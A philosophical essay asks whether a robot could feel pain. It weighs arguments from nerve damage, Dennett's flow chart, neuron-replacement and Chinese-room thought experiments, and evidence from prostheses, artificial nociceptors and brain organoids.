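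The argument from lost pain also relies on what patients do or don't say, which doctors have badly misjudged. Dennett (1978), in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, recounts how some doctors in the 1940s used curare as a general anesthetic for major surgery. Curare is a dart poison that paralyzes the voluntary muscles but leaves the patient awake. The patients lay perfectly still and afterward complained that they had felt every cut. Their doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of them were infants and small children. Eventually a doctor took curare himself in a careful test and confirmed what they had said. Someone with a numb hand can talk, so the same mistake is unlikely.

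The claim in step 3 that injury alone is not enough for pain fits both the medical evidence and how people use the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* tests this by supposing that "pain" names some physical condition of the thigh, which leads to two conclusions that sound wrong. Anesthetizing the thigh would not remove the pain, because the physical condition would still be there. And someone with a phantom limb would have no pain in it, because there would be no thigh to be in that condition.

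The claim in step 3 that pain needs a working pathway is too broad. The burned hand shows only that pain from that injury needed the route from the hand to the brain. Other pains, such as the constant pain that some patients developed after surgeons cut their dorsal roots, may not need such a route.

A working pathway isn't always enough for pain, either. Dennett cites seriously wounded soldiers in field hospitals who showed no discomfort, yet complained bitterly when someone drew blood clumsily. They could still feel pain, and nothing suggests that the nerves from their wounds had all stopped working.

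### The robot with a cut cable

A robot could have a heat sensor in its right hand and a cable running up its arm to a computer in its chest. When the sensor reads above 60 °C, the computer's program pulls the arm back, records damage to the right hand and avoids the hot object for the next hour. If someone cuts the cable at the elbow and rests the hand on a hot stove, the plastic fingers melt. The sensor may still register the heat, but no signal reaches the computer, so the arm stays where it is and the program records nothing.

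The robot's case closely matches the patient's. The damage remains but the reaction has gone, because a piece of hardware broke while the program stayed the same. The reaction depended on both the cable and the program, since a programmer could have caused the same failure by deleting the line of code that reads the sensor. The broken cable therefore doesn't show that the reaction depended only on hardware.

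The robot may feel nothing with or without its cable, but that doesn't affect the comparison, which is about how much anyone can learn from a loss. Cutting a connection removes a part and also stops the information that part was carrying, but Step 4 mentions only the missing part.

Whether a patient with a cut nerve has lost any programming depends on how much of the body we include. If "programming" means the pattern of processing in the whole nervous system, step 4 is false, because the cut has changed that pattern: activity in the hand no longer affects the spinal cord. If it means only what the brain does with incoming signals, the patient's programming may well be intact, but the brain's hardware is intact too, so the numb hand is no evidence about what a brain has to be made of.

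The wounded soldiers raise the same problem in reverse. They felt no pain from their wounds, apparently without losing any part of the pathway. By the reasoning of step 4, their case should show that pain depends on programming and not on hardware. A defender of the argument would rightly object that the soldiers' brains were probably suppressing the signal physically. But then we can't tell from the loss of a pain, however it is lost, whether pain depends on hardware or programming.

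### What each view predicts

We can compare how strongly each view predicts the numb hand. I'll call the claim that only living nerve tissue can produce pain the material view.

A man with a cut nerve can burn his hand and feel no pain. According to the organization view, a system made of any material would feel pain if its parts affected one another in the right way.

Both views predict this. On the material view, the tissue that carried the signal is out of action. On the organization view, the hand no longer affects the brain. Suppose that each view gives the observation a probability of 0.99, leaving 0.01 for surprises such as a few surviving fibers. The numbers are only illustrative, but any equal pair gives the same result. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the material view after the observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities:

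new odds = old odds × (0.99 / 0.99) = old odds × 1

Someone who was 50 percent confident in the material view should still be 50 percent confident, and someone at 80 percent should stay at 80. Studying more patients wouldn't change this, because each case multiplies the odds by 1.

Even a small difference between the predictions would matter. If the probability of a numb hand were only 0.90 on the organization view, the ratio would be 1.1. One patient would raise a person's confidence in the material view from 50 to about 52 percent, and ten independent patients would raise it to about 72 percent. So a defender of the argument needs a reason why functionalists should find a numb hand more surprising than anyone else does, and it is hard to think of one. In Putnam's original version of functionalism, pain depends on input from damage sensors, so he would expect cutting off that input to stop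 the pain.

The numb hand is strong evidence against some other views. If pain were simply tissue damage, or if the mind could sense the state of the body without nerves, the burn should hurt. Suppose that such a view gives the absence of pain a probability of 0.01, while views on which the signal has to reach the brain give it 0.99. The evidence then favors the latter views by 99 to 1, which would move someone from even odds to 99 percent confidence in them.

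### From a part to its material

Step 5 is an inference from the claim that pain needs a certain part to the claim that it needs the material the part is made of. But an engine can need a block without needing it to be iron, and pain could similarly need a nerve without needing it to be living tissue.

When a cut nerve leaves part of a person's arm numb, the numbness doesn't show which of the nerve's properties mattered for pain. The nerve was alive, wet, warm, human, more than half a metre long and able to conduct impulses, and the cut put something with all of these properties out of action at once. The numbness is no better evidence that pain needs something alive than that it needs something more than half a metre long. Lidocaine helps narrow down which properties matter, because it numbs by stopping the nerve from conducting while leaving it alive, wet, warm and just as long.

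Dennett imagines a manufactured copy of a person with the same biochemistry. He expects even a skeptic about robot pain to accept that the copy would feel pain, so being manufactured doesn't rule out pain. He can think of only two reasons why using other materials would make a difference: that organic compounds have abilities no other material could match, or that the biochemistry itself is essential.

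Dennett is too quick to call both answers "highly implausible vitalistic claims". Vitalists believed that living things contain something beyond ordinary physics and chemistry, but a person can give either answer while thinking that cells are entirely mechanical. Both answers still need evidence, and the loss of pain after a nerve is cut doesn't provide it.

### Drugs, mutations and living tissue

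Defenders of the material view have a better argument than the numb hand. Cutting a nerve is crude, but some drugs and mutations affect pain by acting on a particular kind of molecule. Lidocaine acts on sodium channels, and morphine acts on opioid receptors. People born without working Nav1.7 sodium channels can feel a tickle, but a burn doesn't hurt them. Defenders can ask why pain would depend so closely on particular proteins if it were only a pattern of processing. They can also point out that every confirmed case of pain has occurred in living tissue.

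In people, proteins do the processing, so a functionalist should also expect human pain to depend on them. Spilled coffee can stop a laptop from running a spreadsheet by corroding its copper connections, but that doesn't show that spreadsheets need copper. Both views predict that a drug acting on sodium channels will affect human pain, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

Chemically different drugs can also have similar effects on the brain's activity. Dennett gives the example of nitrous oxide, ether and the barbiturate sodium pentothal. He says all three cause unconsciousness by interfering with the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that arouses the cortex. His pharmacology is nearly fifty years old and the details have surely changed, but the example still illustrates the point.

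The woman who felt heat on naloxone still had no working Nav1.7, so the loss of a protein does not show that nothing can be felt without it.

Dennett suggests testing a robot's pain by whether morphine in particular counteracts it. He adds that engineers could arrange this without copying the chemistry of the human body. For example, a chemical sensor could detect morphine and turn down certain signals. Sensitivity to a particular drug therefore doesn't require living tissue, though passing the test would not prove that the robot had felt anything before the morphine.

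Every confirmed pain has occurred in living tissue that also had the organization of an animal's nervous system. Nobody has examined the same organization in another material, so we can't tell from these cases whether pain depends on the tissue or the organization. Something found only in living things so far may still be possible in other materials, as playing chess was before computers were built to do it.

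In *Does illusionism kill sentientism?*, the blogger jacktlab imagines defining "pain" by attending to his own. The state he picks out is both physical and functional, and attending to it doesn't settle which of the two the word names. He concludes that there would be no fact about whether a robot with his functional organization was in pain. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because something other than inward attention might settle what the word refers to.

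The record justifies Robinson's caution about machines built differently from us, but step 6 is the much stronger claim that no machine could feel pain.

### Running a program while numb

Even if pain needed something that living tissue supplies, step 6 would follow only if no other hardware could supply it. Some other arguments for step 6, such as Bishop's comparison of a program with a rock, don't use nerve damage. Another uses numbness, but in an unusual way.

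Pete Mandik, in a handbook chapter also called *Robot Pain*, adapts Searle's Chinese room. Suppose Searle takes drugs that stop him from feeling pain but leave him alert. He memorizes instructions, watches people poke him, and follows the instructions so well that everyone thinks he is suffering. He is running a program for pain but feels none. If he can do this with any program, then running a program isn't enough to make a robot feel pain.

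Cox and colleagues studied children without Nav1.7. The older ones acted hurt after football tackles, although they did not know what pain felt like, so acting hurt is not enough for pain. But a functionalist can say that internal organization matters too, and these children's nervous systems were not doing what other children's do after a tackle.

The case is harder for functionalists to answer if Searle memorizes a program that reproduces the processing of an entire brain. Their best reply is probably that any pain would belong to the system he is running and not to Searle himself, much as one computer can simulate another. The idea of a man carrying someone else's pain in his head is strange, but nobody could memorize such a program, so our intuitions about the case may not be reliable.

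Mandik objects to a different premise, that a person who doesn't seem to himself to be in pain isn't in pain. On some theories of consciousness, people can have pains they aren't aware of, so Searle could be in pain without noticing it. But this possibility does little to show that he *would* be in pain.

### Phantom pain is not software either

An amputee who feels pain in a missing hand still has a brain, a spinal cord and usually many of the nerve cells that served the hand. Phantom limb pain therefore does not show that pain is like software that can run without the body. Someone who thinks that pain needs living brain tissue can expect phantom pain as readily as a functionalist can.

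The robot could have a phantom hand as well. If someone unbolted its right hand, left the cable in place and applied a voltage to the bare end, the program would record damage to the right hand, because it treats any strong signal on that cable as coming from there. The program can do this without the hand, but it still needs a computer to run on.

Phantom pain shows that where a pain is felt depends on how the nervous system handles a signal. Dennett gives another example, a pain that jet pilots commonly get at high altitude. The physical cause is the same each time, but some pilots feel the pain in their cheeks and others in their teeth, depending on whether they have recently had painful dental work.

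Someone who feels pain in a healthy or missing hand is still in pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with seeing a dark patch on the hand. A person who learns that the patch was a hallucination will take back the claim to have seen one, but a person who learns that nothing is wrong with their hand will still say, correctly, that they feel pain there. This point is about what pain reports mean, so it does not settle whether pain needs living tissue or only the right organization.

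### Dennett's third conclusion

Dennett instead thinks cases of lost and altered pain show that our ordinary idea of pain is inconsistent, so no one could build anything that satisfies it.

Dennett first tries to satisfy a skeptic by imagining a computer program that predicts what people do when they are hurt. Someone types in that an anvil has fallen on a person's left foot, and the program prints that the person hops about, screaming. When the skeptic complains that the program leaves out the pain, Dennett adds descriptions of a dull pressure that begins to throb and then becomes agony. The skeptic is still unsatisfied, because the program only describes pain, just as a simulated hurricane only describes a storm.

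Dennett turns the program into a robot. When someone drops a plastic token representing an anvil into a slot labeled "thumb," the robot trembles, whimpers and says where it hurts. A light labeled "dull throb" blinks at the right moments. The skeptic replies that labeling a light doesn't make it a pain. Dennett concludes that the skeptic wants real pain made artificially, as Friedrich Wöhler made real urea in 1828.

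To find out what that would take, Dennett draws a flow chart of human pain. It starts with nociceptors and a gate in the spinal cord, then splits into two paths, one that makes pain aversive and one that identifies its location and quality. Other boxes represent memory, belief, desire and speech.

None of the boxes on the chart is labeled "pain". Dennett considers adding one and jokes that it might contain two little men, one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light comes on. Even if that put pain in the box, it would be the little man's pain, not the person's. So pain must be some combination of what is already on the chart.

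The difficulty is deciding which combination, because the connections between the boxes can fail separately. Some patients on morphine say that their pain is as intense as ever but that they no longer mind it. According to Dennett, this happens when they take the drug after the pain has begun, while those who take it beforehand say they feel no pain at all. Such cases bring two common beliefs about pain into conflict:

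- If you believe you are in pain, you are in pain.
- Pain is always awful.

Together, these two beliefs imply that anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. But the patients on morphine apparently believe they are in pain, and they say it isn't awful. So at least one of the two beliefs is false, unless the patients don't really believe what they say. In that case, none of us could be sure what we believe about our own pain.

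Dennett finds a second conflict in how people talk about painkillers. A textbook says that nitrous oxide makes patients "insensible to pain", as though the pain were still there but they could not feel it. The same book lists the gas among drugs that prevent pain. People accept both descriptions, although the two conflict over whether a pain can exist unfelt.

If no theory can fit all our beliefs about pain, then there is no true theory of pain that a robot could be built to match. By the same reasoning, no human being could feel pain. "But of course we do," Dennett writes. He recommends giving up the idea that pain has essential features and letting brain scientists find the states that normally produce its usual effects. He thinks that with a good theory of those states, engineers could in principle build a robot that fitted it. Despite its title, then, his essay does not argue that pain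 needs flesh.

### How serious is the inconsistency?

Dennett's conflict arises only if people believe that pain is always awful and that we are always right about being in pain. They might instead believe that both are usually true, and then a patient on morphine would be an unusual case rather than a contradiction. Duval and Klein allow for pain asymbolia in the same way. Dennett could answer that this already revises the ordinary idea of pain, as he recommends. He doesn't show that most people hold the stricter beliefs, though some official wording comes close to them. The IASP's 1979 note says that pain is always unpleasant and advises accepting people's reports of pain when there is no sign of injury.

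Doubts about reports from people on morphine do little to defend the two beliefs as strict rules. If it is even possible for someone to believe they are in pain without experiencing anything awful, at least one of the rules has exceptions.

A more basic complaint is that Dennett leaves out the feeling itself. Galen Strawson, in an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, quotes Dennett's later remark that "We're all zombies". Strawson points out that a zombie in the philosophical sense, a being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing, would feel no pain when its arm was shot off.

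In his 1978 essay, Dennett responds to this by imagining a person who fits his flow chart but supposedly lacks some extra ingredient that makes pain real. This person believes he is in pain, gives in under torture and is relieved by aspirin. Dennett says he would not want to tell him that he was lucky to lack real pain. This is a good reply about a person, because we already have reason to think that other people feel things, but it is less convincing about a robot, whose belief that it is in pain may be only a stored sentence. Dennett expects scientific progress to change people's intuitions about such a robot, but the new intuitions could be wrong.

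His recommendation that scientists find the state responsible for pain also leaves the dispute about hardware more open than he suggests, because it doesn't settle how to describe that state. Suppose brain scientists find that pain in people comes from a particular kind of chemical activity in neurons. A silicon robot can't have pain if the word "pain" names that chemical activity, but it might if the word names the organization that the chemicals produce.

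Other philosophers would give up different beliefs. Mandik would keep the belief that we can't be wrong when we seem to be in pain, and give up the belief that we always notice our pains. *Bad by Nature* defends a theory on which pains are episodes in the body that must be bad but need not be conscious. A burned, numb hand might then contain a pain that nobody feels. Step 2 would still be true, since it is only the claim that the person feels no pain, but the usual description of the patient as pain-free would be wrong.

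We could call such changes a new theory of pain or the end of pain as we knew it, and the choice may matter less than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* quotes W. V. Quine, who saw no real difference between explaining mental states as physical states and replacing them with physical states. People once thought that water was an element, and chemists still believed that water existed after they found that it was a compound.

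### A damage detector is not thereby in pain

Identity theorists, functionalists and biological naturalists can all agree that pain requires more than detecting damage, though they disagree about what pain is. A car's collision sensor has no brain, isn't alive, and lacks the connections to learning and preference that Putnam thought pain required. On Dennett's flow chart, it would be at most one box near the bottom. A detector made of living tissue would not be enough either, because after a complete spinal cord injury, a person's leg can jerk in response to a burn the person doesn't feel.

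*Could artificial intelligence feel pain?* (Key and Brown, 2023) uses a comic film scene to challenge the idea that pain is just the link between a stimulus and a response. A chatbot version of the behaviorist B. F. Skinner makes this claim, and another character replies that we should then be giving pain medication to plants, thermostats and cars with collision sensors.

Key and Brown hypothesize that pain requires both a particular algorithm, which they call parallel forwards processing, and a sophisticated neural architecture that can compute it. They don't rule out that an AI might one day feel pain, but they think its behavior alone wouldn't show that it does.

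## What happens when damaged parts are replaced by artificial ones

An engineer could repair the robot with the cut cable by replacing the copper between its elbow and chest with glass fiber. If the arm then pulled back from the stove again, copper was never essential. Cutting the cable could not have shown this, but a replacement can because it keeps the signal while changing what carries it.

Doctors can run the same test on people, who can say whether something hurts. If a patient feels pain again after an artificial part takes over from a dead one, the pain did not need that part to be alive. A failure is harder to interpret, because the part may have had to be alive or the engineers may have copied it badly. Even a success covers only the replaced part, since someone with an artificial fingertip still has a living brain.

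### Brand's warning gloves

The surgeon Paul Brand writes that if he could choose one gift for his leprosy patients, it would be pain. He says this in a *Christianity Today* article adapted from *The gift nobody wants* (1993), his book with Philip Yancey.

Brand tried to build his patients a substitute for pain. He made gloves with sensors that set off a warning signal when the hand was in danger, but the patients ignored it. He then tried an electric shock, which had to go to skin that could still feel. The shock was hard to ignore, but the patients could switch it off. According to a commenter on Hacker News, they would do so, do what they wanted and then turn it back on.

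The sensors did the job of the dead nerve endings, but whatever made the shock unpleasant was in the patient's own living nervous system. We can therefore learn little from the gloves about whether pain depends on particular materials, but more about what a warning needs if it is to protect someone. Unlike the pain of a burned finger, the shock could be switched off and was felt away from the injury.

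A warning can protect someone without hurting. The tingling that protected the man without Nav1.7 was never unpleasant, though he had had years to learn what it meant. Brand's story is a surgeon's recollection of his own patients, and we can't tell from it what they would have learned with more practice.

Sudesh Sivarasu, a biomedical engineer at the University of Cape Town, later made a glove from stretchable fabric with built-in sensors for roughness, temperature and pressure. He gives the example of a patient who can't feel the heat of a metal mug of tea. Mining Weekly's *Smart glove helps leprosy patients* reported in 2014 that a leprosy hospital in New Delhi was testing the glove. Detecting the heat is probably easier than getting patients to act on the warning, because Brand's gloves could also detect danger and his patients carried on anyway.

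### An electronic skin that can hurt

Someone who has lost a hand usually still has much of the nerve that served it, and engineers can send signals into that nerve. Osborn, Dragomir and colleagues (2018) used such signals to make an amputee feel pain when his artificial hand touched something sharp (*Prosthesis with neuromorphic multilayered e-dermis perceives touch and pain*).

The researchers covered the fingertips of the artificial hand with a fabric and rubber skin containing layers of sensors that imitate the receptors in human skin. According to Medical Design Briefs, the artificial skin detects how curved or sharp an object is but not how hot. Its signals controlled electrodes on the surface of the stump, which sent current to the nerves underneath.

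The researchers first had to find out which currents caused which feelings, so they stimulated different places on the stump and asked the volunteer what he felt in his phantom hand. In the World Economic Forum's (2018) example, a current at one spot causes pain in the phantom thumb. The researchers could later use the same current to make the thumb hurt.

One volunteer tested the artificial skin over the course of a year, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine. *Recent Advances in Tactile Sensory Systems* reports that he could tell painful touches from painless ones and could judge the shape and sharpness of objects. In one task, he and the artificial hand both reacted by reflex to a pointed object but not to a round one. The team also recorded his brain activity through the scalp, and the recordings supported his reports of feeling something in the phantom hand.

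The evidence for pain comes from this one man. Amplitude's *Electronic Skin Allows Prosthetic Hands to Touch, Feel Pain* mentions four other amputees who worked with the team, but in other experiments. In a 2018 study of touch, *Targeted Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation for Phantom Limb Sensory Feedback*, Osborn and a different group of colleagues varied the strength and width of the pulses in two amputees.

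A current through the skin of a stump can sting whatever the artificial hand is touching. But the volunteer felt the pain in his phantom hand, which suggests that the current was acting on the nerves that used to serve his real hand.

Phantom limb pain had already shown that people can feel pain in a hand whose nerve endings are gone. With the electronic skin, the pain depended on what the prosthetic hand was touching, so the sensors were doing part of the nerve endings' usual job. Pain can therefore start with a detector that contains no living cells. Everything from the stump inward was still alive, including the nerve fibers, the spinal cord and the brain. The paper's title describes the prosthesis as perceiving pain, but only the man wearing it is known to have felt any.

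### Artificial nociceptors and robot skins

Many newer devices copy how receptors send signals as well as what they detect. Zhong, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Artificial Sensory Neurons*, review devices that turn pressure, heat, light or chemicals into spikes, short electrical pulses like nerve impulses. An ordinary electronic sensor produces a continuously varying signal, which a converter must measure at regular intervals and turn into numbers. An artificial sensory neuron produces spikes directly, which can save power and space. Zhong and colleagues write that these devices, despite their name, imitate the body's receptors rather than its neurons.

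An artificial nociceptor is a device that detects stimuli strong enough to do damage. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* describes a sensor for the place where a leg stump presses against the socket of an artificial leg. Amputation often damages the receptors in the stump, and high pressure there can cause ulcers without the person feeling any warning, as in a foot numbed by diabetes. The sensor is meant to locate the pressure and provide a pain-related signal in time for the person or the artificial leg to adjust.

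Other recent skins detect only touch. *The Next Frontier in Neuroprosthetics*, a 2025 review, describes one with three layers that match the layers of human skin in thickness and stretchiness. Its sensors are placed where two kinds of touch receptor lie in real skin. *Artificial Nervous Systems* describes a sensor that Kweon and colleagues built into a robot hand. Pressing the sensor releases ions inside a gel, which signals the touch and stores a brief memory of it. The hand kept a stable grip for 2,000 seconds without errors from a fading signal.

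The same review describes a device by Wan and colleagues that combines a light sensor with a pressure sensor and sends their signals along a cable that conducts ions. The signals then pass through transistors that behave like synapses, and this makes the device's living muscle fibers contract. This is roughly an artificial reflex, like the jerk of a burned leg after a complete spinal cord injury.

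"Artificial nociceptor" is a fair name for some of these devices, because nociception can occur without anyone feeling anything. "Pain sensor" is more misleading. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Neuromorphic electronic tactile system for human‐level tactile feedback*, point out that even ordinary touch depends on receptors in the skin, the pathways to the brain and what the brain does with the signal. An electronic skin replaces the receptors. Nobody knows whether anything in a robot does what the brain does with the signal.

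### Stimulating the sensory cortex

Surgeons have also implanted electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, near the far end of the sensory pathway, in a small number of people with spinal cord injuries. A weak current there makes the person feel something like a touch on their own numb hand, although no signal has come from the hand. The electrode replaces the function of the skin, nerve, spinal cord and thalamus, which would normally detect a touch and relay the signal to the cortex.

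These implants typically produce feelings of touch, pressure or tingling. Stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain, and the exceptions that Baron and Devor note are mostly around the back of the insula. In those cases, an electrode can replace the whole incoming route for pain too, at least in a brain that developed with the usual signals.

The brain in these cases is still entirely biological. The electrode starts activity in living neurons but does not replace them. A replacement device would have to take in signals from the surrounding cells, process them as the missing neurons did, and pass the result on.

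### A human pain pathway in a dish

Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi and colleagues at Stanford built a chain of human neurons that runs from sensory cells to cortex, which they describe in *Human assembloid model of the ascending neural sensory pathway* (2025). In contrast to the electronic skin, the chain is living tissue, but it has no body and no complete brain.

Goldman (2025), in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment*, explains how researchers made the neural pathway. They turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells, which can become almost any kind of cell. They then used chemical signals to turn the stem cells into four types of organoids, or tiny balls of cells, resembling the dorsal root ganglion, the dorsal spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each organoid was about two millimetres across and contained close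 to a million cells.

The researchers, led by Sergiu Pasca, then placed the four balls in a row. About 100 days later, the balls had fused into a strand about a centimetre long. It contained nearly 4 million cells, compared with about 170 billion in an adult brain. The balls' neurons had grown into one another on their own and formed working connections in the right order.

When the researchers put capsaicin on the sensory ball, waves of activity followed. They also changed the gene for the Nav1.7 channel in the sensory cells. A mutation that causes extreme pain in people made spontaneous waves more frequent. When the researchers disabled the channel, the sensory cells still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical, but the rest of the strand no longer fired in step with them.

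In the dispute about people born without working Nav1.7, this result favors MacDonald and colleagues, who think that many of these people's nociceptors still fire. But Pasca says the strand represents an early stage of fetal development, so it can't show whether nerve fibers die back from the skin as a person grows up.

Pasca says the strand doesn't feel pain, because other parts of the brain would have to process its signals first. This is very likely true, but it is an inference, since the strand can't report what it feels. The strength of the inference depends on where pain occurs in the brain. If it occurs in the somatosensory cortex, as Galdino and colleagues suggest, the strand would contain a small version of every main stage of the route. If pain needs a distributed group of areas or the brainstem, the strand lacks most of what pain requires.

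Sitaraman reports in *Neural Assembloids Recreate a Key Pain-Sensing Circuit in a Dish* that the strand also has no blood vessels, immune cells or connections to other brain circuits. She quotes the pain scientist Kirsty Bannister, who was not involved in the work, as saying that such models "cannot model the pain experience". Sitaraman adds that the strand lacks the descending pathway "that creates the feeling of pain". That claim is too strong, because the fibers that run down from the brain adjust the incoming signal, but nothing suggests that they create the feeling by themselves.

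*Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* states that today's brain organoids are very unlikely to be complex enough to feel anything, but cites the Stanford strand as a reason to consider the question before organoids become more complex. *Advances in patient-derived brain organoid models and emerging ethical questions* (2026) also discusses the subject and describes the strand as an example of how far the technique has come.

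If the strand feels nothing, living human neurons are not enough for pain, even when they connect in the right order and respond to chili pepper. People who think only living tissue can feel pain can accept this, because they claim only that living tissue is necessary. But they then have to say what else is needed, and the obvious answer is more of the brain's organization.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

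Surgeons cannot yet replace a person's neurons with chips, so philosophers have imagined it. In Mandik's version, the patient is called NaturalPete. Each operation replaces one cell of his nervous system with a chip that responds to the neighboring cells, and affects them, just as the old cell did. As the neighboring cells are replaced too, each chip comes to interact with other chips instead of neurons. When no neurons are left, the patient has become RobotPete.

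RobotPete has the same pattern of causes and effects as NaturalPete at the level of whole cells, although the insides of the cells are different. Mandik calls him a "coarse-grained causal isomorph". The argument that he feels pain runs as follows:

1. If a copy with this pattern feels pain because it has the pattern, robot pain is possible.
2. Surgeons could turn you into such a copy without your ever ceasing to seem to yourself to be in pain because of the replacements.
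3. If you seem to yourself to be in pain, you are in pain.
4. So a copy with the pattern feels pain because it has the pattern.

Therefore, robot pain is possible. The second premise still holds if surgeons use a general anesthetic, because it allows the pain to stop during an operation as long as the anesthetic, not the chip, is what stops it.

Engineers could in principle build RobotPete from scratch, but Mandik makes the change gradual so that each of us can imagine being the patient, waking up after every operation and finding that a sore foot still hurts. We could only watch a newly built robot from outside, as with Lycan's android Harry.

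The second premise is the problem. Each chip is designed to affect its neighbors just as the old neuron did, so the patient's muscles will move as they would have with the original neurons. He will wake up and say that his foot still hurts, whatever he feels. Someone who thinks pain needs living tissue can say that the pain faded as the neurons were replaced and that the patient could not notice or report the change. Anyone who simply imagines that the foot would still *seem* to hurt is assuming that this view is wrong.

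David Chalmers, whose version of the argument is probably the best known, replies that if the pain faded, a patient halfway through the replacement would have only a faint ache but would sincerely insist that he was in agony. His reasoning would be sound, yet he would be badly mistaken about his own pain, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. People can be that mistaken, since some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, but those patients have lost some of the brain's processing and RobotPete has lost none. The reply makes fading pain look unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

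### The numbed man with a program

Mandik's second argument reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses the case in which drugs stop Searle from feeling pain while he follows memorized instructions for acting hurt. Searle has to memorize them because of a weakness in the original Chinese room. There, a critic can say that the man is only one part of a larger system, along with the rulebook and the cards, and that the whole system understands Chinese. If he keeps everything in his head, no rulebook or cards are left to appeal to. The argument has these steps:

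1. If robot pain is possible, there is some program that would put anyone who ran it in pain, just because they were running it.
2. Searle could run any program without seeming to himself to be in pain.
3. If a person doesn't seem to himself to be in pain, he isn't in pain.
4. So Searle could run any program without being in pain because of it.

Therefore, robot pain is impossible.

At least one of the two arguments must fail. Mandik compares their third premises, which are easy to confuse. The replacement argument assumes incorrigibility, the principle that people who seem to themselves to be in pain always are. The Searle argument assumes self-intimation, the converse principle that people who are in pain always seem to themselves to be in pain.

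Mandik prefers the replacement argument because he knows of a theory that keeps incorrigibility and rejects self-intimation. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. A pain can go unnoticed if the person has no such thought, so self-intimation fails. The thought can also occur without the pain, but Rosenthal still counts the person as consciously in pain, which preserves incorrigibility. Mandik can find no basis for rejecting incorrigibility while keeping self-intimation, as a defender of the Searle argument would need to do.

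This is a weak reason for choosing between the arguments, because not everyone reads Rosenthal's theory as Mandik does. On another reading, a conscious pain requires both the pain and the thought, so a person with only the thought would be wrong to think he was in pain, and beliefs about one's own pain would not be incorrigible. Mandik mentions this reading and accepts that his comparison is far from proving that robots can feel pain.

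Another, simpler objection to the Searle argument is that its first premise, which Mandik treats as obvious, may be false. A robot might feel pain because of how its parts physically affect one another, not because it runs a program. In that case, the argument fails even if nobody ever has an unnoticed pain.

### Whether a chip can do what a neuron does

Whether a chip could replace a neuron, in the imagined surgery or a real one, depends on how much of the neuron it would have to copy. Mandik accepts that a chip can't share all of a neuron's causal properties, because silicon and living cells differ chemically. If it did share them all, no experiment could distinguish it from a neuron. But he assumes that neurons respond to only some of what their neighbors do, and that a chip could reproduce that part.

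A chip that copied only the timing of nerve impulses might leave out a large part of what a nociceptor does. It would miss the way opioids can reduce how much glutamate the cell releases, and the way a cell's recent activity can change the chemicals it later sends out, as with enkephalin in Minett and colleagues' experiments. Patients with such chips might get no relief from morphine. As long as a chip had living neighbors, it would also have to release real glutamate or excite them another way.

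An engineer could try to add each effect that the artificial part lacks, as Dennett does with his sensor for morphine. There might be only a few such effects, or there might be so many that only something very like a neuron could produce them all, a view that Klatzmann and Doerig call Type B. Real replacements could test this view, because each artificial part that worked would count against the claim that only living tissue can do that part's job.

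The other possibility is the Type A view, on which pain could depend on a property of neurons that doesn't affect any other cell. Even replacing the whole brain couldn't test this, because the patient would still say his foot hurt whether or not he felt pain. The robot with the glass fiber was an easier case because the only question was whether its arm would move.

The outer parts of the pain pathway already look replaceable. A sensor can do part of a nerve ending's job, and an electrode can produce a sensation without any signal from the skin. Nobody has yet replaced cells in the dorsal horn, thalamus or cortex with a device that does the same work and then asked the patient whether a burn still hurts.
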